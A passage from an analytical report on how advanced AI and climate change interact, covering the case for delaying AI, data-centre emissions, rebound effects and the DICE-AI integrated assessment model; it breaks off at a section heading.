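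That constraint looks much more real today. Even UNEP's most ambitious path back to 1.5°C relies on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide, and Greenland's ice sheet might not regrow even after a complete return to pre-industrial levels.

The cost of sunk capital may be smaller than it first appears. Campiglio, Dietz and Venmans (2026), in *Optimal climate policy as if the transition matters*, modelled an economy in which closing fossil-fuel plants early and building clean ones quickly are both expensive. The best policy still halved emissions in ten years. Company data showed that a small group of very dirty assets causes a large share of emissions, and owners can retire these early at low cost. The main obstacle was how fast the world could build clean energy.

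Delay is also costly to reverse in Campiglio and colleagues' model. The cost of expansion rises with the square of the amount invested relative to the existing stock, so a country that starts late and then hurries pays more for each wind farm. They also found that economic shocks and swings in the climate barely changed the best early cuts, which suggests there is little to gain by waiting to see how these turn out. But their shocks did not include a technological breakthrough that made today's clean equipment obsolete, and the prospect of one could make waiting worthwhile.

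In theory, irreversibility could justify either faster or slower emissions cuts. Recent evidence favours faster cuts, at least for the dirtiest plants, because closing them early costs little and a melted ice sheet may not regrow for tens of thousands of years.

### Precaution when both choices carry irreversible risks

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a broader account in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Any loss of life or time is irreversible in the strict sense, so irreversibility alone cannot justify expensive precautions. Sunstein distinguishes two reasons for taking it seriously. The first, as in the dam example, is the value of flexibility, which depends on how much people expect to learn. The second is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, destroy something that money cannot replace, which can justify caution even if nobody expects to learn anything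 more.

Catastrophic harm needs separate treatment from irreversible harm, because some irreversible harms are small and some enormous ones can eventually be repaired. Sunstein argues that governments should fully account for even unlikely catastrophes, including knock-on effects such as panic and economic breakdown. They may also reasonably pay extra to avoid such catastrophes, as people do when they buy insurance. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, it sometimes makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But precautions can also cause irreversible or catastrophic harm, which governments will overlook if they apply a rule that covers only the harm being prevented.

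Milkoreit and Willcock (2025), in *Governance of Earth System Tipping Points*, argue that uncertainty about where tipping points lie strengthens the case for precaution. This is persuasive for emissions cuts, since cutting too much mostly wastes money, while cutting too little could mean losing an ice sheet. It is less helpful for deciding how fast to build AI, because there could be danger in building it too slowly as well as too fast, and it is unclear where either danger begins.

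Choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome may not settle whether to delay AI. If AI could cause extinction and climate change could not, the rule would favour delay. But if climate change might also contribute to extinction, however small the chance, both options have the same worst outcome and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Deciding then requires at least rough estimates of how likely each outcome is.

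### Delaying AI while the planet warms

A government that delays advanced AI can still build it later. But emissions continue during the delay, and the climate could pass a point of no return that AI might have helped the world avoid.

The dam example shows how to compare the two. Suppose building advanced AI now has the same payoffs as the dam, so that waiting is better by 4. Let *m* be the chance that the climate passes a point of no return during the delay, *u* the chance that AI built now would have prevented this, and *L* the resulting harm. Waiting is still the better choice as long as:

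*m* × *u* × *L* < 4

If *m* is 10% and *u* is 20%, the climate harm would have to exceed 200 to justify building AI now. That is about seventeen times the loss if AI goes badly, which is 12. If both chances were close to 100%, a harm of just over 4 would be enough. The numbers are invented, but they show that a conflict between the two risks depends on several conditions holding at once.

The value of delaying AI development depends on whether people learn something in the meantime that could change what they do next. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. This is only partly true of AI. Researchers can improve their methods of testing and inspecting models on existing systems, but they may have to build a much more capable system to learn how it behaves. If most of the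 useful knowledge comes from building such systems, waiting has little value, although small, closely contained experiments might supply some of that knowledge.

The delay must also keep the choice open. A country that waits while a rival builds the same system gives up its influence without avoiding the danger. If a temporary ban became politically impossible to lift, the world would lose AI's benefits.

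The length of the delay matters only if the climate is close enough to a threshold. For Greenland, a few years probably make little difference. Five years of emissions at the present rate would add about 50 billion tonnes of carbon, a tenth of what remains before the lower of Höning and colleagues' limits, and AI could not have prevented all of it. For coral reefs, warming has already passed 1.2°C, Abrams and colleagues' central estimate of the threshold, so AI could now help mainly by bringing temperatures back down.

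A short delay matters most for systems that can change quickly. The sinking of water south and west of Greenland, which can shut down separately from the rest of the Atlantic circulation, may be one such system. Abrams and colleagues put its threshold between 1.1°C and 3.8°C of warming and say the shutdown could take only years to decades. They also report that the wider circulation seems sensitive to the speed of warming as well as the amount. Nobody knows how close either is to a threshold, so a conflict here is possible but hard to establish. Governments could try to hold temperatures down during a delay by reflecting sunlight, but stopping suddenly would cause rapid warming, so that choice would also be hard to undo.

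AI would also have to do something for the climate that existing technology and policy could not do in the same time. Closing the dirtiest coal plants, for example, does not require advanced AI. If Campiglio and colleagues are right that the pace of clean construction is the main limit, AI would help most by speeding up factories, permits and grid connections. A better solar cell would help less in a country that could not install the cells it already had.

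Even very useful AI creates a conflict only if its benefits come from the same systems that create the danger. If engineers can use specialised models to run power grids or search for battery materials, a government can allow those models and still delay more general systems that might escape control. It can also cut emissions by other means while it waits. Each tonne avoided reduces the chance of passing a climate threshold during the delay, which gives the government more time to find out whether advanced AI is safe to build.

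## How AI could worsen or ease climate change

*Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation* (Kaack, Donti and colleagues, 2022) divides AI's effects on emissions into three categories. Computing causes emissions through AI's electricity use and the manufacture of its hardware. Particular applications can cut emissions, for instance by balancing a power grid, or raise them, for instance by helping an oil company find a new field. AI can also change the economy as a whole, perhaps by making it grow faster. Emissions from computing are the easiest to measure and get most of the attention, but the other effects are probably larger.

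### Emissions from computing

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used figures on the electricity used by data centres, which run AI and most other online services. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*, 2026). The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world total. Centres built specifically for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and their consumption should triple by 2030.

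The IEA's newest projections, in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, are similar. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) puts data centres' electricity use at about 1,000 TWh by the end of the decade, double the current level. Emissions would rise by less, 70%, because the electricity supply gets slightly cleaner. On these figures, each unit of electricity would cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than now.

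IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia put data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is roughly 0.5% of all carbon dioxide from energy, according to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026). The IEA expects about 350 million tonnes by 2035, or 2% of the power sector's emissions, but the total could reach 500 million if companies adopt AI very rapidly. These figures cover all data centre work, so AI's own share is smaller, but they exclude emissions from making chips and constructing buildings.

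Fossil fuels will supply much of the growth in data centres' electricity use. Kitson reports that by 2030, gas will supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, and coal will supply nearly half in China. In the European Union, renewables will supply about 70%. Data centres are also the world's largest buyers of renewable electricity, according to Kommersant's *МЭА* (2026), but buying clean power only cuts emissions if it leads to new clean plants. MIT Sloan describes a technology company that advertised a carbon-free data centre because it had bought power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant produced no more than before, so other customers had to take more power from a grid that gets nearly 60% of its electricity from coal and gas.

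American developers who face a long wait for a grid connection are also planning their own gas plants. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030. To be reliable, such a plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre requires. Many of these plants may never be built, since only about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building.

### Applications that cut or add emissions

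The IEA estimated how much AI could cut emissions in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing applications. The estimated saving was 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly five times what the agency then expected data centres to emit in its central projection, according to OGN's *Digital Transformation*. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) gives the saving as around 5% of energy-related emissions and quotes the IEA's judgement that this is far less than climate change requires.

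AI could also reduce emissions from power generation by improving forecasts of supply and demand, which let grid operators waste less wind and solar power. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings* gives an example in which a 1% increase in the use of renewables saves 120 million tonnes of emissions by 2035.

The IEA's estimate is weakest in assuming wide adoption. The agency's *AI and climate change* reports no momentum towards adoption on that scale. The agency's 2026 analysis puts the potential energy saving in 2035 at 13 exajoules, or 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use. Energy companies told the agency that their biggest obstacle is a lack of digital skills. They also lack data, since policies that make electricity data open cover only 10% of the world's consumption.

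In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimated a much larger saving of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, counting other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide. The saving comes from AI, which could speed up the spread of low-carbon technologies in electricity, food and road transport. Better-run wind and solar power would save about 1.8 billion tonnes, and electric and shared cars would save 0.5 to 0.6 billion. The remaining 0.9 to 3 billion would come from meat and dairy substitutes that companies improve using AI, so nearly all the difference between the low and high estimates depends on what people choose to eat.

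This estimate is higher than the IEA's partly because it counts the spread of other technologies as an effect of AI. That is reasonable if AI is the reason people adopt them. But solar panels and electric cars were spreading quickly anyway, and nobody can observe how fast they would have spread without AI. The IEA's method has less of this problem, but it leaves out any technology that AI has yet to help invent.

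AI can also make fossil fuels cheaper. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that oil and gas companies already use it extensively to find and extract fuel at lower cost. There is no good estimate of how much extra fuel people burn as a result, but even a small increase could matter. Oil and gas cause roughly 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. If AI lowered prices enough to raise consumption by 2%, the extra 400 million tonnes would exceed the IEA's central projection for emissions from all data centres in 2035.

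### Why efficiency can save less than expected

Greater efficiency makes an activity cheaper, so people do more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Estimates of avoided emissions are often calculated as if people will do the same things with less energy.

Suppose a delivery company's lorries use 30,000 litres of fuel a year, and AI finds routes and driving speeds that cut fuel use per kilometre by 20%. If the lorries drive as far as before, they use 24,000 litres, and the company saves 6,000. But the company can now charge less, so customers order more and the lorries drive 10% further. They then use 26,400 litres, and the company saves only 3,600. This rebound cancels 40% of the expected saving. If the distance rose by 25%, the saving would disappear. A larger rise would make the lorries burn more fuel than before AI, which is known as Jevons' paradox. *From Efficiency Gains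 to Rebound Effects (2025)* applies that idea to AI's own use of resources.

In general, if AI cuts the energy needed for each unit of an activity by a fraction *s*, and the activity grows by a fraction *g* as a result, energy use changes from 1 to:

(1 − *s*)(1 + *g*)

This is the direct rebound. In the indirect rebound, the company and its customers spend the money they save on other things that cause emissions, such as a new warehouse or a holiday.

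Growth in AI use can outweigh gains in energy efficiency. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI did all the world's conventional internet searches as simple text queries, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. AI-focused data centres would have had to do about fifteen times as much work to use 50% more electricity while energy per task fell tenfold. Some of that growth would have happened without cheaper computing, so not all of it is a rebound effect.

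### Faster growth and delayed savings

Sterman and Turliuk argue that the most serious climate effect of AI could be faster economic growth. They use En-ROADS, an online climate simulator. Climate Interactive's *New in En‑ROADS* (2026) describes how the simulator treats AI. Users can change how fast AI grows, how efficient it becomes and how clean its electricity is, and see the effect on global temperature.

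AI's own emissions add perhaps 0.1°C of warming by 2100, according to an analysis reported by MIT Sloan. In that analysis, making AI four times as energy-efficient barely changes the result, partly because cheaper AI leads to more use. AI also raises productivity, and a larger economy uses more energy. If AI eventually makes world output 25% larger and governments adopt no new climate policies, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. This growth adds about three times as much warming as AI's computing.

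AI could also help invent cleaner technologies, but companies would still have to test them, raise money, and build factories and supply chains. The emissions from AI come first, creating what Sterman and Turliuk call a carbon debt. Even if later savings offset every tonne, the extra warming in the meantime can do lasting damage, such as melting ice that does not regrow.

Sterman also tested how much a single breakthrough would help. In *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, Walsh reports an example in which AI halves the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grows much faster and displaces some coal and gas, but it also displaces wind and solar, so the benefit to the climate is negligible. Not every clean kilowatt-hour should therefore be counted as an emissions saving. But this result may not hold for a breakthrough in an area with few clean alternatives, such as cement, or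 for several advances at once.

The same growth would cause less warming in a cleaner economy, so estimates of its effect depend heavily on the baseline. The simulator's baseline is 3.3°C of warming, higher than the 2.8°C UNEP projects under current policies. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the *World Energy Outlook* projects at least 2.4°C and that the world's carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025.

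The effect of AI-driven growth on energy demand also depends on which industries grow. The IEA estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. It expects much of that growth to be in knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where extra output takes relatively little energy. For example, a law firm that uses AI to handle twice as many contracts does not need twice as much office space. Giles (2026), in *AI Boom Could Add Nearly a Million Tons of CO₂ Annually*, reports a far smaller effect for the United States, about 0.02% of the country's carbon dioxide emissions.

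Still, it is unclear from the IEA's own figures whether AI would raise or lower energy demand overall. AI could save 3% of energy through better technology if everyone adopts it, while faster economic growth would add 1% to 4%. Businesses would have to overcome obstacles the IEA describes to achieve the savings, but growth would raise demand without anyone planning it. If emissions rose in line with energy demand, growth would add roughly 0.3 to 1.2 billion tonnes in 2035. The low end is about as much as data centres emit, and the high end is over three times as much.

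The argument about timing is weaker when applied only to emissions from computing. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget* argues, as Sterman and Turliuk do, that a tonne emitted today immediately uses up part of the remaining carbon budget, while savings may come much later. One study estimated that AI would add almost 3 billion tonnes of CO2 before its savings begin to outweigh its footprint, according to Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is less than a month of the world's current emissions and would warm the planet by under two thousandths of a degree. Extra emissions large enough to endanger an ice sheet would have to come mainly from faster growth.

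### Forecasts and warnings

AI can also reduce the harm that a given amount of warming does, for example by improving weather forecasts. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The AI model outperformed the physics-based one by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. It used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, so poorer countries might eventually run such models themselves.

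A more accurate forecast of a storm's track gives a city more time to evacuate and spares people outside the storm's path from leaving unnecessarily. But many people die in storms and heatwaves that were forecast, because no warning reached them or they had nowhere safe to go. The 20% improvement in prediction could therefore reduce deaths by a much smaller percentage.

Forecasts would help less in the kind of disaster that could kill hundreds of millions of people. If harvests were about to fail in several major grain regions in the same year, a few months' notice would let governments release stocks and farmers plant other crops. But exporting countries could also use that time to ban grain exports before the shortage began, as several did with rice in 2007 and 2008. These bans would raise prices for the countries that most needed to import. Whether an early warning saves lives therefore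 depends on how far governments trust each other.

### Misinformation and climate politics

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment from December 2025, looks beyond AI's energy use to systemic environmental risks, which it defines as harms that arise mainly from building AI into economies, societies and infrastructure. It traces these harms to conditions such as weak regulation, secrecy and the concentration of power in a few companies. Those conditions allow other problems to grow, including rebound effects, dependence on infrastructure that is hard to replace, and damage to the information people rely on. The assessment recommends compulsory environmental assessments before developers release models or deploy them on a large scale.

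The assessment is most useful as a list of risks to look for. It draws on a literature review and six interviews, two for each of its case studies on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste. Schön and colleagues say the interviews illustrate their framework and do not show how common the problems are. They also set out only to describe risks and do not weigh them against AI's benefits.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that AI need not become superintelligent to raise existential risk. They hypothesized that if AI spreads false information and weakens trust, societies will find it harder to agree on a response to other dangers, including climate change. They mapped the possible causes and effects but did not measure any of them.

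Newer experiments show that AI can change political opinions in either direction. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training methods and instructions that made the models considerably more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), however, a short conversation with a chatbot reduced Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months.

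So the mechanism that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed is plausible, but the evidence does not show that AI has weakened climate policy. In both experiments, people talked to a chatbot that researchers had set up to persuade them. Outside an experiment, people choose which systems to use, and rival campaigns can use AI too. A change in opinion must also last until an election and then affect what a government does. Climate policy may still be vulnerable, because its opponents only need to delay it, and confusion can be enough to do that.

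### Which effects could change the risk of catastrophe

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, includes environmental risk among six catastrophic risks from AI. But Chin counts several million deaths as catastrophic, while this report uses 800 million as a guide. To cause that many deaths through the climate, AI would have to change temperatures substantially or make societies much worse at coping with them.

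UNEP's figures imply that every 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.05°C of warming. That allows a rough comparison of the estimates:

| Effect | Change in yearly emissions by 2035 | Change in warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, IEA central projection | +0.35 billion tonnes | +0.01°C |
| AI's own emissions, Sterman and Turliuk | no figure | +0.1°C |
| AI raises world output by 25%, Sterman and Turliuk | no figure | +0.3°C |
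| Wide adoption of existing applications, IEA | −1.4 billion tonnes | −0.05°C |
| Faster spread of low-carbon technologies, Stern and colleagues | −3.2 to −5.4 billion tonnes | −0.1 to −0.2°C |

The temperatures for the IEA and for Stern and colleagues are based on the yearly amount staying at its 2035 level until 2100. This assumption is for convenience, since AI's effects could grow as it improves or shrink as economies become cleaner. The assumption explains much of the gap between the first two rows. To add 0.1°C, AI would have to emit an average of nearly 3 billion tonnes a year for the rest of the century, about eight times what the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035.

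Data centres at the IEA's level are therefore too small to change the risk of a climate catastrophe noticeably, but the effect of growth might be large enough. As a rough guide, Kemp and colleagues put the yearly chance of simultaneous maize crop losses at 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. If the chance rises steadily between those points, an extra 0.3°C adds about 12 percentage points, while 0.01°C adds less than half a point. Even so, a bad maize harvest is much less severe than a global catastrophe.

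AI would increase climate risk most in futures where that risk is already high, which an average estimate of its effect does not show. If the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists expect, each additional tonne causes more warming, and the world is already hotter. Economic growth also adds most to emissions when governments fail to replace fossil fuels. Each tonne of emissions that AI helps avoid would also prevent more harm in these futures.

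AI's possible savings range much more widely than the table shows. Existing applications could reduce catastrophic risk only slightly, even if everyone adopted them. New technology that made clean steel, cement and electricity cheaper than the alternatives everywhere could reduce it far more, but whether advanced AI would deliver that technology soon enough is a separate question.

Politics could matter more than any of the effects in the table. Climate Action Tracker projects 0.8°C less warming if governments keep all their promises than if they continue their current policies. If AI-driven misinformation caused governments to give up a quarter of that reduction, warming would be 0.2°C higher, about twenty times the contribution of data centres. AI could reduce warming by as much if it helped governments agree on emissions cuts and enforce them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also warn that an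 AI arms race could make countries less willing to cooperate on other problems, which would hinder emissions cuts even if voters understood climate science.

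## A model that joins AI, economic growth and warming

Adding up separate estimates of AI's effects on the climate leaves out how those effects interact. Faster growth raises emissions, and the extra warming damages the economy, leaving less money for AI and clean energy. Economists study such feedbacks with integrated assessment models, computer models that link an economy, its emissions, the resulting warming and the damage from that warming. In August 2026, three researchers published a version of the best-known such model with AI added.

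### How an integrated assessment model works

The original model is DICE, short for Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus, an economist, first developed it around 1990, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls it the most influential model of its kind. DICE treats the whole world as one economy. The latest version, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) describe in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, works in five-year steps:

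1. Workers and capital, such as factories and machines, produce the world's output.
2. Production releases carbon dioxide, except for the share that the economy pays to avoid.
3. The carbon dioxide builds up in the air and warms the planet.
4. Warming destroys a fraction of output. People consume part of what is left and invest the rest in capital for the next period.

In each period, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest and how far to cut emissions to maximise the combined welfare of all generations. Consumption in the distant future counts for less, partly because later generations will probably be richer.

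The model also gives the social cost of carbon, the value today of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Cutting a factory's emissions by a tonne is worthwhile if it costs less than this. Estimates vary widely. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* gives a preferred figure of $185 a tonne, with a range from $44 to $413. Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026) describes a study that included ocean damage, which earlier work had left out, and raised the figure from about $51 to $97.

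### How DICE-AI adds AI to the economy

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses a model called DICE-AI. The model has a separate AI sector, with 0.3% of the world's workers and about $0.95 trillion of capital in 2020. The planner now also decides how much output to invest in AI.

AI speeds up growth in two ways. By helping with research, it raises productivity, so that the same workers and machines produce more. Productivity grows at the rate DICE already projected, plus an extra amount:

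extra growth = *θ* × (*y* − *y*₀) / *A*ᵝ

Here *y* is the output of the AI sector, *y*₀ is the AI output already implicit in DICE, *A* is the level of productivity and *θ* sets the strength of the effect. The exponent *β* accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. When *β* is 2, doubling productivity cuts the effect of a given amount of AI to a quarter.

AI also automates work, which raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital from 30% towards 34% or 40%, depending on the scenario. Output then depends more on machines, which the economy can build more of, and less on workers, whose number the model fixes in advance.

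AI can also reduce the harm from warming, for instance through better flood forecasts. In DICE, warming of *T* degrees destroys a fraction of output equal to 0.003467 × *T*², which is 3.1% at 3°C and 7% at 4.5°C. Ye and colleagues multiply this by a factor that shrinks as AI capital grows:

damage = [0.58 + 0.42 × (*K*₀ / *K*)⁰·¹⁷³⁶] × 0.003467 × *T*²

*K* is the AI capital in a given year and *K*₀ is the amount in 2020. In 2020 the factor in square brackets is 1, so AI prevents no damage. By 2050, AI capital has grown to $51.5 trillion and the factor has fallen to 0.79, so AI prevents about a fifth of the damage. AI can't prevent more than 42% of the damage, however much of it the world builds. That limit comes from assuming that AI could eventually prevent half the damage in some areas, including health, farming and climate catastrophes, and none of it in others, such as tourism and migration.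 Ye and colleagues acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for how much damage AI can prevent.

The emissions equation covers AI's computing, its applications and its effect on growth:

emissions = (1 − *μ*) × (1 − *Ω*) × (*σ*ₘ × *M* + *σ*ₖ × *K*)

*M* is all capital outside the AI sector, and *σ*ₘ and *σ*ₖ are the emissions from each dollar of *M* and of AI capital. A dollar of AI capital causes more emissions because data centres use so much energy. Economic growth raises emissions by increasing *M*. *Ω* is the fraction of emissions that AI applications remove at no cost, and *μ* is the fraction of the remainder that the economy pays to remove. Ye and colleagues set *Ω* so that applications cut emissions by 3 billion tonnes in 2035, about halfway between the IEA's estimate and that of Stern and colleagues. *Ω* can never exceed 10%.

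### Two futures for AI

In one scenario, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did and makes output per person 14% higher by 2100. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth in output per person more than doubles, as it did in each of three past ones. In the first three rows below, the growth rates exclude climate damage, and the other figures assume very weak climate policy.

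| | DICE without the AI boom | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output per person, 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs, weak policy | – | 21% | 27% |
| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs, optimal carbon tax | – | 3.64% | 1.14% |
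| Warming by 2100, optimal carbon tax | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |

In the information-technology scenario, economic growth adds 12.8 billion tonnes to emissions in 2100 and computing adds 9.9 billion. In the industrial-revolution scenario, computing adds 40.4 billion tonnes, nearly twice as much as growth. AI applications then remove about a tenth of the total in both scenarios, too little to offset the increase.

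Ye and colleagues express each gain or loss as the permanent percentage change in everyone's consumption that would have the same effect on welfare. In the information-technology scenario, AI is equivalent to a 7.6% increase, and the warming it adds is equivalent to a 1.6% decrease, about a fifth of the gain. In the industrial-revolution scenario, the gain is 87% and the loss is 23%. These losses include only the warming that AI adds, not the much larger part of climate change that would happen anyway.

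The social cost of carbon also depends on the kind of AI. If AI resembles information technology, the 2025 cost falls from $84 to $61 a tonne under weak policy, because AI prevents more harm than its modest emissions cause. The 2100 cost rises from $492 to $4,239 a tonne if AI resembles an industrial revolution.

The optimal carbon tax nearly eliminates the climate costs of AI, but in the industrial-revolution scenario it still allows 3.3°C of warming, which is above the level that Kemp and colleagues call extreme. The planner accepts this warming because the modelled economy grows fast enough to afford the damage easily. Whether a real society could afford it depends on famine, migration and war, which DICE-AI does not simulate.

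### Why climate policy makes AI more worthwhile

Ye and colleagues found that the best share of output to invest in AI is higher under stricter climate policy. In the industrial-revolution scenario, the best share in 2100 is 5.1% under weak climate policy and 12.7% if governments hold warming below 2°C. In the information-technology scenario, it rises only from 3.3% to 3.7%.

Warming lowers the return on AI by destroying part of the output that AI helps to produce. The planner also counts the emissions that AI causes, and when climate policy is weak, investing less in AI is one of the few ways left to reduce them. If the rest of the economy runs on clean energy, that reason to invest less disappears. But technology companies bear little of the harm from their emissions, so weak climate policy might not make them invest less.

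In DICE-AI, AI makes warming worse, which is a form of compounding risk. Cutting emissions also makes AI a better investment, which is a form of what economists call complementarity, where each of two policies makes the other more worthwhile. This gives a politician who wants more AI a reason to support climate policy, but it does not mean that AI reduces climate risk.

The difference matters because DICE-AI does not include any danger from AI. If more investment in AI also made people more likely to lose control of it, a 2°C limit could reduce climate risk but increase the risk from AI. An extra 7.6% of world output is a large investment in AI. How much danger it added would depend on what the money bought, since safety research and tools for running power grids pose very different risks from systems that can act alone.

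### Whether AI has to raise emissions

Ye and colleagues calculate that AI would stop adding to emissions only if its applications cut the economy's carbon intensity, or emissions per dollar of output, by about 28% in the information-technology scenario and 90% in the industrial-revolution scenario. The larger cut is like going from Pakistan's carbon intensity to Sweden's. Sweden, which has an effective carbon tax, once took 26 years to make a comparable cut.

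The model limits the emissions cut from AI applications to 10%, so its results could hardly have shown AI lowering emissions overall. That limit is a judgement about the literature, not a result of economic theory. Stern and colleagues' highest estimate is a 24% cut in the industries they studied, so a 28% cut is ambitious but not absurd. A 90% cut through better use of existing technology is much harder to believe.

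DICE-AI also leaves out the possibility that AI will make clean technology cheaper, which may be its greatest potential benefit for the climate. The model keeps DICE's fixed assumption that the cost of replacing all fossil fuels falls by 1% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. In the model, AI can therefore more than double the growth rate of the world economy without making solar panels, batteries or clean steel any cheaper than they would otherwise have been. This might be reasonable if AI mostly improves office work, but it is implausible if AI transforms research in every field. Even then, new inventions would need factories and permits before they cut emissions.

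The model's starting estimate of AI's emissions may also be too high. Ye and colleagues set the sector's 2020 emissions at 220 million tonnes, which covers all data centres and the manufacture of their equipment, but they divide this by a capital stock estimated from investment in AI alone. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) counted only emissions from running AI-oriented data centres. They estimated 20.4 million tonnes in 2024, rising to 68.7 million in 2030 under current policies.

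If the true starting figure were a tenth of the one in DICE-AI and everything else stayed the same, computing would add about 1 billion tonnes in 2100 in the information-technology scenario and 4 billion in the industrial-revolution scenario. After the 10% cut from applications, total emissions would be about 68 and 78 billion tonnes. Both are still above the 61.8 billion in DICE, because economic growth alone raises emissions past that level. In the information-technology scenario, however, an 18% cut from applications would be enough to bring emissions down to the DICE level.

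In a separate model, Sterman and Turliuk found that AI's effect on growth would add about three times as much warming as its computing. In DICE-AI, growth adds only slightly more emissions than computing in one scenario and about half as much as computing in the other. In both models, AI would add to warming without stronger climate policy, but the main cause differs. If growth is the main cause, cleaning up data centres will not solve much of the problem.

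Both results depend on weak climate policy. DICE-AI's carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching only about $43 in 2100. At that price, DICE projects 3.4°C of warming even without the AI boom, well above UNEP's projection of 2.8°C under current policies. Under a strict 2°C limit, AI would not push warming past 2°C, but would make the limit more expensive to meet. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) tests a wider range of policies, combining nine of them with four paths for data-centre growth. It takes those paths from the IEA, whereas in DICE-AI investment in AI responds to the climate.

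### How the damage estimate changes the answer

The damage equation is the least certain part of the model. Ye and colleagues tried two alternatives from a review of earlier studies. One gives lower losses than DICE, and the other reduces the economy's growth rate each year, so the losses accumulate.

| How 3°C of warming harms the economy | Share of gains lost, AI like information technology | Share of gains lost, AI like an industrial revolution |
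|---|---|---|
| Output is 3.1% lower (DICE) | 21% | 27% |
| Output is 2.1% lower | 5% | 25% |
| Yearly growth is about 0.6 percentage points lower | 106% | 45% |

These figures assume weak climate policy. A loss of 0.6% a year leaves the economy about a quarter smaller after 50 years. In the information-technology scenario, the climate damage from AI then equals 106% of its gains, so people would be better off without the AI boom. An optimal carbon tax reduces that share to 8%. Changing the weight given to future generations matters less, moving the 21% figure only between 17% and 32%.

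The evidence does not settle whether climate damages are low or high. *Balancing Growth in a Warming World* (Bilal, Ingrand and Känzig, 2026) shows that existing estimates support two very different policies. If damages are low, the best policy allows 3 to 8°C of warming a century and improves welfare by 1%. If they are high, the best policy limits warming to 0.4°C a century and improves welfare by 26%.

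All three versions are least reliable when warming is extreme. Barrage and Nordhaus say that DICE's damage equation is not well suited to warming above 4°C, and that the studies behind it generally omit extreme weather and social unrest. In the industrial-revolution scenario, warming passes 4°C this century and eventually reaches 6.9°C under weak policy. At 6.9°C, the DICE equation gives a loss of only 17% of output, before counting any help from AI. Population follows a fixed projection, so the model cannot represent warming or AI killing a tenth of humanity.

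Moderate warming also appears less harmful in DICE than in other research. In the industrial-revolution scenario, AI raises warming from 3.4°C to 4.2°C, which increases damage in DICE from 4% to 6% of output. On Kemp and colleagues' figures, the same warming would raise the yearly chance of simultaneous maize losses from roughly 62% to at least 86%. Losing two percentage points of output is hardly noticeable in a fast-growing economy, but repeated failures of a staple crop could bring down governments.

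Finally, DICE-AI assumes that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide always causes 3°C of warming. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed climate feedback assumptions systematically underestimate policy-relevant economic risks*, argue that models like DICE underestimate economic risk because the processes that limit warming weaken as the planet heats up. Ye and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations to test their emissions and temperature results, but they varied only three assumptions, all about AI, so the range they report leaves out the hottest futures.

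### Models with interacting tipping points

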